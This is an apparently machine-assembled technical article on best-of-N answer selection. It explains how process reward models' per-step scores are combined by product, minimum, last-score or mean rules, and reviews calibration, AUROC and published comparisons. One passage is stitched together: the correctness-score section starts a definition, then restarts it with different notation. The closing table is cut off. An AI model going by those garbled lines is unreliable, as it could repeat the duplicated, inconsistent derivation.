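# Best-of-N selection with per-step and per-token rewards: how the aggregation rule affects accuracy

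## How best-of-N selection turns step scores into a choice

Best-of-N selection is a way to improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The model generates N answers to the same problem, a scoring model rates each one, and the answer with the highest rating becomes the output. Most research on the method uses mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer.

Many scoring models rate every step of an answer's reasoning, or every token (a word or piece of a word). Ranking answers requires a single number for each one, so an aggregation rule combines the ratings, for example by taking their product, minimum or average. Papers often describe this rule in only a sentence, but two rules can pick different answers from identical ratings. The combined number can also be used to estimate how likely a single answer is to be right without comparing it to others, but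 a rule that works for ranking may not work for this, or vice versa.

### The procedure

The language model samples N answers, called candidates, with enough randomness that they differ. The full sequence of steps or tokens in a candidate is its trajectory. A program splits each candidate into steps, and a scoring model assigns a number to every step. The aggregation rule f then reduces each candidate's step scores r₁, …, rₖ to a single score, f(r₁, …, rₖ), and the procedure returns the candidate with the highest score.

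How a solution is split into steps depends mostly on its layout. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits solutions at blank lines, and other groups split them at line breaks. The same argument can therefore count as four steps or nine, depending on how the model formats it.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a typical way to score steps. A special marker follows every step, and at each marker the scoring model assigns probabilities to the words "Yes" and "No". The step score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. Some newer scoring models write a critique of the step before giving a score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes these models as generative. Both designs produce one number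 per step, so the difference hardly matters for aggregation.

### From outcome to process reward models

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI applied the procedure to mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They assembled GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned model. They marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

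Accuracy rose as the number of samples per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong solutions that the verifier scores very highly. A larger pool is more likely to contain one, and choosing the highest-scoring solution tends to select it.

Their verifier is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to a whole trajectory. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an ORM takes a problem q and a solution x and outputs a probability, p = ORM(q, x). A process reward model (PRM) instead outputs a probability for each step, pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ), given the problem and all earlier steps.

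The distinction between outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models is not sharp, because an ORM can also produce a score at every token. Cobbe and colleagues trained their main verifier this way because it ended up more accurate than one that predicted only at the end. Selecting a solution with such an ORM usually means using only the last score.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, also using GSM8K. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, giving 9,856 step labels that each recorded whether all the steps so far were correct. With 96 samples per problem, 14.1% of final answers were wrong with the PRM, 14.8% with the ORM and 22.3% with a plain majority vote. Both reward models chose answers by weighted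 vote, which did about one percentage point better than taking the single highest score. The PRM and ORM may have done about equally well because the ORM had apparently learned to check steps, although it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the case for PRMs much stronger, using far more annotation and MATH, a harder set of competition-style problems. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Choosing from 1,860 candidates per problem, a PRM built on GPT-4 picked the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It clearly beat both the ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with N. Because the two reward models had been trained on different data, the team repeated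 the comparison with small models and identical training solutions, and process supervision still did better. They explain the earlier tie by scale. A little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and it does better only when there are more step labels.

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the probability that every step is correct, which they computed by multiplying the step scores. They called this "an important but straightforward detail" and found that using the minimum step score instead made little difference.

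### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from labelled steps, so what its scores mean depends on how those steps were labelled. Human annotation is the oldest and most expensive source of labels. The PRM800K annotators marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative one.

Monte Carlo labels need no annotators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and measure that potential by experiment. They cut a solution off after the step in question, have a language model (the completer) finish it several times, and count how many of the completions reach the known right answer. There are two ways to turn the count into a label:

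- hard label = 1 if at least one completion is right, otherwise 0
- soft label = number of right completions ÷ number of completions

If three of eight completions succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and trained on the hard labels for convenience. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

The remaining source of step labels is a language model acting as judge. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, wanted a PRM for law, biology, philosophy and other subjects where step labels did not exist, so they asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to find the earliest bad step in each of 84,098 solutions. They estimate from a manual check of a small sample that about 75% of the solutions carry correct labels, not far below the roughly 80% they cite for PRM800K. When they removed the definitions of good and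 bad steps and the reference answer from the judge's instructions, agreement with the human check on the solutions labelled fully correct dropped from 83% to 7%.

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared all three sources on two tests. The first was ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. Its metric is F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The second was best-of-8 selection, with results averaged over seven benchmarks.

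| Source of labels | Training solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. The best-of-8 scores differ by only one point, and all three PRMs used the product as the aggregation rule whether or not it suited them, so those scores are weak evidence for any ranking. The gap in finding errors is much larger, and human labels gave the best results with under a third of the data. The rankings differ partly because best-of-N selection gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues found that such solutions are common, especially on hard problems.

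To fix this, they kept only the solutions on which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed about where the error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it found errors roughly as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. A recent review, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), still reports that automatic step labels can be worse than those from judges and humans, and that filtering by agreement helps.

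### Correctness scores and value scores

The three sources provide two different kinds of labels. Human annotators and model judges produce correctness scores, which estimate whether a step is right. Monte Carlo completions produce value scores, which estimate the chance of reaching a right final answer from that point. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) therefore describes PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels as essentially a type of value model. The token-by-token verifier of 2021 was also a value model.

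On easy problems, a step's correctness and value scores are mostly correlated. On a very hard problem, a flawless first step should get a correctness score near 1, but its value score may be 0.1 because most continuations fail. An arithmetic slip that the completer tends to correct should get a correctness score near 0, but its value score may be 0.6.

A value score also depends on who finishes the solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes this explicit by splitting a PRM's error into two parts. Let r be the PRM's score for a partial solution, q₁ the true success rate when the model behind the training labels completes it, and q₂ the true success rate for the model now in use. Then

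r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first bracket is the PRM's estimation error. The second remains even if the PRM is perfect, because a strong completer can reach the right answer from some partial solutions where a weak one fails. Correctness scores don't have this second term, because whether a step is right does not depend on which model writes the next one.

### The aggregation rules, with an example

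The table below gives the formula for each rule and applies it to three invented candidates for one problem. Their step scores are:

- A = (0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.95, 0.92)
- B = (0.80, 0.78)
- C = (0.98, 0.97, 0.98, 0.97, 0.98, 0.97, 0.98, 0.70)

| Rule | Formula for k steps | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ | 0.448 | 0.624 | 0.589 | B |
| Minimum | smallest of r₁, …, rₖ | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 | B |
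| Last | rₖ | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.70 | A |
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₖ) ÷ k | 0.864 | 0.790 | 0.941 | C |
| Geometric mean | (r₁ × … × rₖ)^(1/k) | 0.852 | 0.790 | 0.936 | C |
| Sum | r₁ + … + rₖ | 4.32 | 1.58 | 7.53 | C |
| Maximum | largest of r₁, …, rₖ | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 | C |

Every candidate wins under some rule. B has no highly rated step, but it is short and has no very weak step. Under the product, C's first seven scores multiply to only 0.842, although none of those steps looks doubtful, and the final 0.70 puts C just behind B. A final score of 0.75 would have put C ahead. Using only the last score favours A because the dip in its middle doesn't count. The sum favours C largely because it has eight steps, and C would still win if the PRM had scored every one of them 0.55.

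The geometric mean is the k-th root of the product, so the two rules can rank candidates differently only when the candidates have different numbers of steps. Programs often add the logarithms of the step scores instead of multiplying the scores, which gives the same ranking as the product. The sum in the table is a different rule, because it adds the raw scores. Scorio, a software library for combining sampled answers, includes the maximum only "for completeness".

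There is no standard aggregation rule. Scorio uses the last score by default. Wang and colleagues took the minimum. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs trained as right-or-wrong classifiers and the minimum for those with real-valued outputs, and the standard baseline in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* ranks by the average. The choice of rule can change which candidate is selected. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) found that the product and the geometric mean picked different candidates on 216 of 500 MATH problems, though with almost equal accuracy.

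### Majority voting and pass@N

The usual measure of success is selection accuracy, the share of problems on which the selected candidate has the right final answer. It depends partly on how good the candidates are, so two reference points help in interpreting it.

Majority voting returns the candidates' most common final answer without using scores, so a reward model is useful for selection only if it beats majority voting. Weighted voting combines votes and scores by adding up the scores of candidates that share a final answer and returning the answer with the largest total.

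The other reference point is pass@N, the share of problems on which at least one of the N candidates is right. No rule that picks from the pool can score higher. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of N tries is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1, that is 57% with 8 candidates and 97% with 32. A random pick is still right only 10% of the time, so nearly all of the potential gain depends on the selection.

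In practice, selection misses much of the possible gain. In the best-of-8 tests by Zhang and colleagues, majority voting averaged 66.2% and pass@8 was 74.7%, a gap of 8.5 points. Their early PRMs all scored below majority voting. Their best 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 67.6%, and the 72-billion-parameter version reached 69.3%, closing a little over a third of the gap.

### Two uses for the same number

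Choosing among candidates for one problem only requires that right ones score higher than wrong ones, so the absolute values of the scores don't matter. Uncertainty estimation is more demanding because it requires estimating how likely a single trajectory is to be right, without an answer key. The trajectory might be a solution to a problem or the record of an agent that has called tools, edited files and reported that it has finished.

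Uesato and colleagues used their reward models to select a solution, then withheld the answer if the solution's score fell below a threshold. Withholding 30% of answers cut the error rate on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%. The threshold works only if scores are comparable across problems, which selection doesn't require.

A common measure for the second use is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right trajectory scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose an easy problem has a right trajectory scored 0.9 and a wrong one scored 0.8, while a hard problem has a right trajectory scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0.4. Best-of-N selection picks the right trajectory for both problems. But the right trajectory for the hard problem scores below the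 wrong one for the easy problem, so the right trajectory scores higher in only three of the four right–wrong pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC still measures only how well the scores rank trajectories. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a scorer is well calibrated, about 80% of the trajectories it scores near 0.8 should be right. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measures calibration with the Brier score and the expected calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by stated probability, then averages the gap between each bin's mean probability and its actual success rate, weighted by bin size. Neither calibration error nor AUROC is enough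 alone. A scorer that gives every trajectory the overall success rate as its score has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

Park and colleagues found that even leading PRMs often overestimate the chance of success, most of all for weaker models and unfamiliar, harder problems. They point out that this does not harm ranking, because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores preserves the selection. Changing the aggregation rule can also preserve the order. When every candidate has five steps, the product and the geometric mean always select the same one, but if its steps all score 0.9, its estimated chance of being right is 0.59 under the product and 0.90 under the geometric mean.

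## What each aggregation rule assumes

Multiplying step scores gives the probability that a whole solution is right only if the scores are a particular kind of probability. Using the minimum or the last score requires different assumptions, and which rule fits depends largely on the PRM's training labels.

### Correctness scores: the product and the minimum

Let zₜ be 1 if step t is right and 0 if it is wrong. By the chain rule of probability,

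Let zᵢ = 1 mean that step i is right. The probability that all k steps are right is the product of each step's probability of being right, given that all earlier steps are right:

P(all k steps right) = P(z₁ = 1) × P(z₂ = 1 | z₁ = 1) × … × P(zₖ = 1 | z₁ = … = zₖ₋₁ = 1).

The product of a PRM's step scores equals the probability that every step is right if each score is the probability that its step is right, given that all earlier steps are right. This holds even if the steps aren't independent.

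Multiplying step scores assumes that the steps are independent if each score is the unconditional probability that its step is right. Suppose a solution recalls a formula in step 1 and applies it in step 2. The formula has an 80% chance of being right, and step 2 is right exactly when the formula is. The unconditional probabilities are both 0.8, so their product is 0.64, even though both steps are right 80% of the time. If step 2 is instead scored on the condition that step 1 is right, its probability is 1, and the product is 0.8, which is correct.

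Human step labels usually suit the product. Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first wrong step, so a step appears in their training data only if every step before it is right. A PRM trained on such data learns something close to the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right. At test time it must also score steps that follow an error, which it never saw in training. This does little harm if the wrong step got a low score, because the product is already low. But if the wrong step got a high score, the later steps may all score high too, since they follow correctly from it.

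Even an exact product is stricter than selection accuracy, which also counts right answers reached through a wrong step.

The minimum requires less of the scores. All the steps can be right only if the weakest one is, so

P(all k steps right) ≤ the smallest of P(z₁ = 1), …, P(zₖ = 1).

The chance that all the steps are right is at most the smallest step probability. This holds for unconditional probabilities, however the steps depend on each other, and for conditional ones, because multiplying the smallest factor by numbers no larger than 1 cannot raise it. The bound is exact when all the uncertainty comes from one shared source, as in the formula example, where the minimum gives the correct 0.8. If no two errors can occur together, the chance that all the steps are right is 1 minus the sum of the error probabilities. For ten steps that are each right with probability 0.95, the chance that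 all ten are right can therefore be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, and it is 0.60 if the steps are independent.

If each step's score is its probability of being correct, the minimum score is an upper bound on the chance that the whole solution is correct. Ranking by this bound can go wrong when one candidate has more doubtful steps than another. The minimum ranks a solution with ten steps scored 0.90 each above one with two steps scored 0.89 and 0.99. If the steps are independent, the longer solution has only a 35% chance of being entirely correct, while the shorter one has an 88% chance.

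The mean of the steps' unconditional probabilities of being correct is the expected share of correct steps, whether or not the steps are independent. The mean is a poor guide when a single error ruins the answer, because a score of 0 on one step of a 20-step solution lowers it by at most 0.05.

### Value scores: the last step

Let Vₜ be the value score after step t, meaning the probability that the final answer will be right. Vₜ is then the average of Vₜ₊₁ over all the ways the model might write the next step. Once the model has written that step, Vₜ₊₁ replaces Vₜ as the forecast. The last value, Vₖ, takes the whole solution into account, so if the values are exact, the earlier ones add no information about whether the answer is right.

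Multiplying value scores therefore counts the same doubt repeatedly. If a solution's chance of success is 0.6 after every one of four steps, it ends with a 0.6 chance of being right, but the product is 0.13. With ten such steps the product would be 0.006, for the same chance of success. It would make sense to multiply the relative changes instead:

(V₁ ÷ V₀) × (V₂ ÷ V₁) × … × (Vₖ ÷ Vₖ₋₁) = Vₖ ÷ V₀,

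where V₀ is the model's success rate on the problem before it has written anything. All candidates for a problem share the same V₀, so this ranks them exactly as the last score does.

The table compares two invented four-step solutions.

| Rule | (0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 0.98) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.98 | 0.60 | first |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | second |
| Product | 0.132 | 0.130 | first, barely |

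If these are value scores, the first solution started with a low chance of success, perhaps because the problem is hard, but later steps went well. It has a 0.98 probability of being right and the other has 0.6, so ranking by the last score picks the better solution and reflects the true gap between them. If they are conditional correctness scores, the first solution probably made an error in its first step, and the 0.98 means only that its final step is sound if the earlier ones are. Both solutions then have about a 13% chance of being correct throughout, so their nearly equal products are accurate.

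In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a PRM on soft Monte Carlo labels from 16 completions per step, and they describe its scores as value estimates. The last score gave more accurate selection than the minimum or the product, which earlier groups had used. Snell and colleagues believe their soft labels explain why the last score did better, but they did not test this. They note that taking the last score amounts to using the PRM as an ORM. It still beat an ORM built on the same base model, so training on step labels may improve a scorer even when selection uses only its last score.

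With a real PRM, every score contains some error, and an earlier score can hold information that the last one lacks. The last-score rule assumes that the final score is the most reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that in existing PRMs a significant proportion of the minimum scores fall on the final answer step, so the minimum and last-score rules give those solutions the same score.

### How the number of steps changes the score

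An extra step can lower the product of the step scores but never raise it, so the product is slightly biased against longer solutions, as Lightman and colleagues note.

If step scores are exact conditional probabilities, the product isn't biased against longer solutions. Suppose a solution has two steps, scored 0.81 and 0.99, and a different layout splits the first into two lines, each with a 0.9 probability of being right given that the earlier lines are right. The product is 0.802 either way, while the minimum rises from 0.81 to 0.90 and the geometric mean from 0.90 to 0.93. The product does penalize length when a PRM scores harmless lines slightly below 1. At 0.98 each, twenty extra harmless lines cut the product by about a third.

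Zheng works out the opposite case, where a solution loses a step and the other scores don't change. He removes the 0.7 from the scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9). In the last column of the table, the first 0.9 is removed instead.

| Rule | Removing a step raises the score if | All four steps | Without the 0.7 | Without the first 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | its score is below 1 | 0.454 | 0.648 | 0.504 |
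| Geometric mean | its score is below the geometric mean | 0.821 | 0.865 | 0.796 |
| Minimum | it alone has the lowest score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Last | it is the final step and the one before scores higher | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Deleting step j divides the product by rⱼ, so the product rises whether or not the argument needed that step. Removing the 0.7 raises it by 43%. The geometric mean rises by only 5%, and it falls if the deleted step was better than average. In logarithms, its change is

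(ā − log rⱼ) ÷ (k − 1),

where ā is the average log score before the deletion. Dividing by length thus removes the automatic reward for brevity, but a solution can still gain by leaving out its shakiest step. Zheng treats the two rules as ends of one family, in which the sum of the log scores is divided by k^α. Setting α to 0 ranks candidates as the product does, and setting it to 1 ranks them as the geometric mean does.

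In practice, deleting a step changes the other scores, because the PRM scores the shortened text from scratch. The change in the log of the product is then −log rⱼ plus the changes in the log scores of the remaining steps. If removing the 0.7 step leaves the final step unsupported, and its score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the product is 0.432, lower than before the deletion. The algebra alone therefore doesn't show how often omitting a step raises the product, although when Zheng rescored shortened solutions, the selected solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean.

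### Scoring errors in long solutions

The product may also become less accurate as solutions get longer. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that small errors in the step scores compound, and that this helps explain why PRMs lost their advantage over ORMs outside mathematics.

Let uₜ be the true conditional probability that step t is right, and let δₜ = log rₜ − log uₜ be the PRM's error on a log scale. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the log of the product is off by δ₁ + … + δₖ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs. Lee and colleagues assume that each step's error has a variance of at least σ², and that the covariances add up to no less than −γk, which limits how far errors can cancel. It follows that

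average of (total log error)² ≥ (σ² − 2γ) × k.

If σ² is greater than 2γ, the squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. With independent errors of about 10% per step, the product is typically off by a factor of 1.2 after 4 steps and 1.6 after 25. The upper bound derived for ORMs doesn't depend on length.

The proof is sound, but the contrast with ORMs follows mostly from Lee and colleagues' assumption that the variance of an ORM's error has the same upper bound for all solution lengths. An ORM may well judge a 40-step solution less accurately than a 4-step one, and the argument doesn't rule this out.

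The lower limit on the variance is also questionable. It applies to a fixed problem and solution, but an ordinary PRM returns the same scores each time for the same text, so its error there has no variance. The assumption makes sense only if the randomness has another source, such as retraining the PRM on different data. Even then, a line that restates the problem should add almost no error, so a solution made longer by such lines need not have a larger total error.

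Taking the product of the step scores also assumes that if the final step is right, all the earlier steps are right. Lee and colleagues report that 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench have a right final answer after at least one wrong step. The product is too low for these solutions even if every step is scored correctly. PRMs did particularly badly on them.

The theorem also concerns the product, while the discriminative PRM in the experiments (one that outputs scores directly, without writing a critique) used the minimum. On a log scale, the error of the minimum cannot exceed the largest error on any single step, so it doesn't accumulate in the same way. Long solutions hurt the minimum because they give the PRM more chances to score a correct step very low. If this happens to 2% of correct steps, independently of each other, it will happen at least once in 10% of flawless 5-step solutions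 and in 55% of flawless 40-step ones. In the experiments, however, this PRM's gain over majority voting had a correlation of only −0.06 with average solution length, against −0.61 for the generative PRM.

Compounding per-step errors in a product doesn't necessarily harm selection. A PRM that scores every step 5% too low still ranks candidates of equal length correctly, because all their products shrink by the same factor. But if a 20-step solution has a 90% chance of being right, its product will be about 0.32, which is useless as a probability. The geometric mean avoids this accumulation because independent errors average out as steps are added, but it doesn't estimate the chance that the whole solution is right.

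### Ranking within a problem and across problems

Selection would make the same choices if each problem's scores were on a different scale, but uncertainty estimation needs a common scale. AUROC doesn't change if the same increasing transformation applies to all scores, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it to evaluate confidence scores whose numerical scale is unreliable. But AUROC can change a great deal if the transformation differs between problems.

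*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how far the two uses can diverge. Two problems are equally common. On the easy one, 90% of candidates are right, and on the hard one, 10% are. The score depends only on the problem, so every candidate gets 1 on the easy problem and 0 on the hard one. We then draw one right and one wrong candidate at random from the combined pool.

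- With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the right one comes from the easy problem and the wrong one from the hard problem, so the right one scores higher.
- With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, it is the other way round, and the right one scores lower.
- With the remaining probability of 0.18, both come from the same problem and tie, which counts half.

The pooled AUROC is high, at 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, but all the candidates within each problem tie, so selection is random. It is right 50% of the time on average, the same as if the model had answered once.

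The earlier example with an AUROC of 0.75 showed the reverse, with perfect selection but weaker separation across problems. AUROC can be much lower while selection stays perfect. If right and wrong candidates score 0.3 and 0.2 on the easy problem, and 0.9 and 0.8 on the hard one, the pooled AUROC is 0.19, because in 81% of pairs of one right and one wrong candidate, the right one comes from the easy problem and scores below the wrong one from the hard problem.

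A well-calibrated score can still fail to separate right and wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) describes a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Scoring every easy answer 0.95 and every hard one 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all answers to a question the same score. The paper reports a similar pattern in experiments on nine models and four datasets, where votes were weighted by the models' confidence in their own answers. With the confidence method that had the lowest calibration error, 0.005, a 10-sample weighted vote used 10% fewer samples than an unweighted vote of the same accuracy. With another method, whose error was 0.030, it used 46% fewer. How often a right answer scored above a wrong answer to the same question predicted these savings better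 than calibration error did. The experiments used weighted voting rather than best-of-N selection, but both depend on comparing answers to the same question.

Zhou and colleagues studied token-level certainty, which is how strongly a model favours particular next tokens, averaged over a response. In every combination of five models and four certainty measures, certainty was better at predicting which questions a model would tend to get right than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. Information about the question's difficulty appeared early in the response, while information about the answer's correctness was more concentrated near the end.

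An early value score mostly reflects how hard the problem is, which is nearly the same for all candidates. A rule that includes this score, such as the mean, could help compare trajectories across problems but add little when selecting among candidates for the same problem. Length might have a comparable effect on the product rule. If harder problems get longer solutions, their products will tend to be lower, which can raise the pooled AUROC even if length doesn't help identify the correct candidate.

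### Why larger pools depend on the top scores

Selection uses only the highest score in each pool, and with more candidates that score comes from further up the distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this exactly. Let Q(u) be the share of right answers among candidates at quantile u of the scores for their problem, so that u = 0.99 is the 99th percentile. The selected candidate lies below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. The selection accuracy is therefore a weighted average of Q:

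accuracy(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du.

For N = 1, all quantiles count equally. As N grows, the weight moves towards the highest quantile, u = 1. The selected candidate comes from the top 1% of the distribution with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 8% for N = 8, 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256.

The aggregation rule determines which candidates are in that top 1%. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is a single line that gives an answer without reasoning, and the PRM scores it 0.97. Under the product rule, it ranks above a careful ten-step solution with 0.99 on every step, which scores 0.90. Suppose also that these one-line answers fill the top 1% and only 20% of them are right, while 70% of the other candidates in the upper half and 30% of those in the lower half are right. The table shows the resulting accuracy, and what it would be if 70% of the top 1% were right.

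| N | Top 1% is 20% right | Top 1% is 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 66% | 70% |
| 64 | 46% | 70% |
| 256 | 24% | 70% |

As N grows, accuracy first rises, then falls below that of a single random answer. AUROC within the problem hardly reveals the flaw, since it is 0.69 with the bad top 1% and 0.70 without it when candidates in the same group count as ties.

Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy can decline as N grows only if Q declines somewhere. If Q rises and then falls, accuracy either does the same or moves in one direction throughout. They also show that a flaw confined to the top share d of scores changes accuracy by at most 1 − (1 − d)^N. A test with 8 candidates can therefore miss a flaw that lowers accuracy when selecting from 256. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 doesn't prevent such a decline, because the formula uses only their ranks.

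Whether accuracy declines as N grows depends on the scorer's largest errors. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a larger N never hurts. If extreme noise values are much more common, as in Student's t-distribution, accuracy eventually returns to that of a random pick, because a very high score then reflects a large error more than high quality. If bad answers have noisier scores than good ones, even normally distributed noise can push accuracy below that of a random pick.

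Declines in accuracy at larger N were real but uncommon in these experiments. The tests used reward models that score whole answers, so they measure the effect of N but don't compare aggregation rules. On 500 MATH problems with 256 candidates each, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline when a reward model called Tulu-3 8B was given both the question and the answer. When the model was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at N = 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format caused no clear decline, so the change of format may partly explain the drop.

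Gui and colleagues also examined 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 candidates per problem. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all of which involved writing code, candidates scoring in the top eighth were less accurate than candidates overall. With one of these models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and then fell by 5.9 points. With three others, any selection by score did worse than a random pick, by 8 to 17 points at N = 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting N would help (AUROC 0.97 versus 0.98). A flaw visible only in the top scores, like the one in the invented example, is therefore possible but was not typical in these data.

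## Comparisons of rules on the same mathematics solutions

The most direct way to test an aggregation rule is to keep the PRM and the candidate solutions fixed and change only the formula that combines the step scores. Several groups have done this with mathematics problems, mostly in appendices to papers on other topics. They compared the product, the minimum and the last score, and most of the differences were small.

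### The first comparisons

Lightman and colleagues compared four ways of scoring solutions on 1,860 candidates for each of 500 MATH problems. They used either the product or the minimum of the step scores, and counted neutral steps as either good or bad. Annotators could mark a step as neutral if, for example, it was technically valid but misleading or a poor suggestion. The PRM and the model that wrote the candidates were both based on GPT-4.

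| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst variants are only four problems apart. The product is ahead by three problems in the first row, and the minimum is ahead by two in the second.

Both rules choose from the same pool, so a problem affects the comparison only if one rule picks a right answer and the other a wrong one. If this happens on a share d of n problems, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √(d ÷ n). Even if it happened on only 2% of the 500 problems, the standard error would be 0.6 points, which is as large as the larger of the two gaps, so these results are no reason to prefer either rule.

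Later papers used different aggregation rules. Wang and colleagues used the minimum step score with Math-Shepherd, whose PRM was trained on hard Monte Carlo labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the minimum for best-of-N selection and the product of step scores for weighted voting. Its reward models were trained on the easier levels of MATH, then used to select among solutions that Llemma 7B and 34B models generated for problems of all levels.

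There is a plausible reason to treat best-of-N selection and weighted voting differently: selection uses only the order of the scores, while voting adds them up, so their size matters. If one ten-step solution scores 0.99 on every step and another scores 0.90, their votes have nearly equal weight under the minimum (0.99 and 0.90), but under the product the second has less than half the weight of the first (0.35 against 0.90).

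Snell and colleagues then found that the last score beat both the minimum and the product, and suggested that their soft Monte Carlo labels were the reason. Testing that idea requires comparing PRMs trained on different kinds of labels, which the Qwen team did a few months later.

### The Qwen team's comparison of 11 reward models

Zhang and colleagues argue that the best rule depends on how a PRM's training labels were produced. They report that the last score did significantly better than the product and the minimum for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a model judge. This matches the theory that the last score suits value scores, while the product and the minimum suit correctness scores.

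The paper's appendix gives results for 11 PRMs under all three rules. Each PRM selected from eight candidates per problem, in one test generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and in another by Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. The table shows average accuracy in percent across seven benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH, Minerva Math, GaoKao 2023 En, OlympiadBench, College Math and MMLU STEM). Bold marks the best rule for each PRM and generator.

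| PRM | Labels | 7B: last | 7B: product | 7B: minimum | 72B: last | 72B: product | 72B: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** | 68.0 | **68.1** | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 | 66.6 | **69.4** | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 | 67.5 | **69.3** | 67.8 |
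| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | **69.5** | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** | 68.6 | **69.4** | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge agree | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 | 69.5 | **69.9** | 69.7 |
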